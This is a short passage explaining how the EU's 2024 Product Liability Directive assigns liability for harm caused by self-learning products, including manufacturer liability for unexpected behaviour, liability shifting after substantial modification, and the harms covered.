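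Compensation in the EU depends partly on the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning, among other factors. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable in the manufacturer's place. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination by itself, so the insurance agent's clients would have to rely on other laws.
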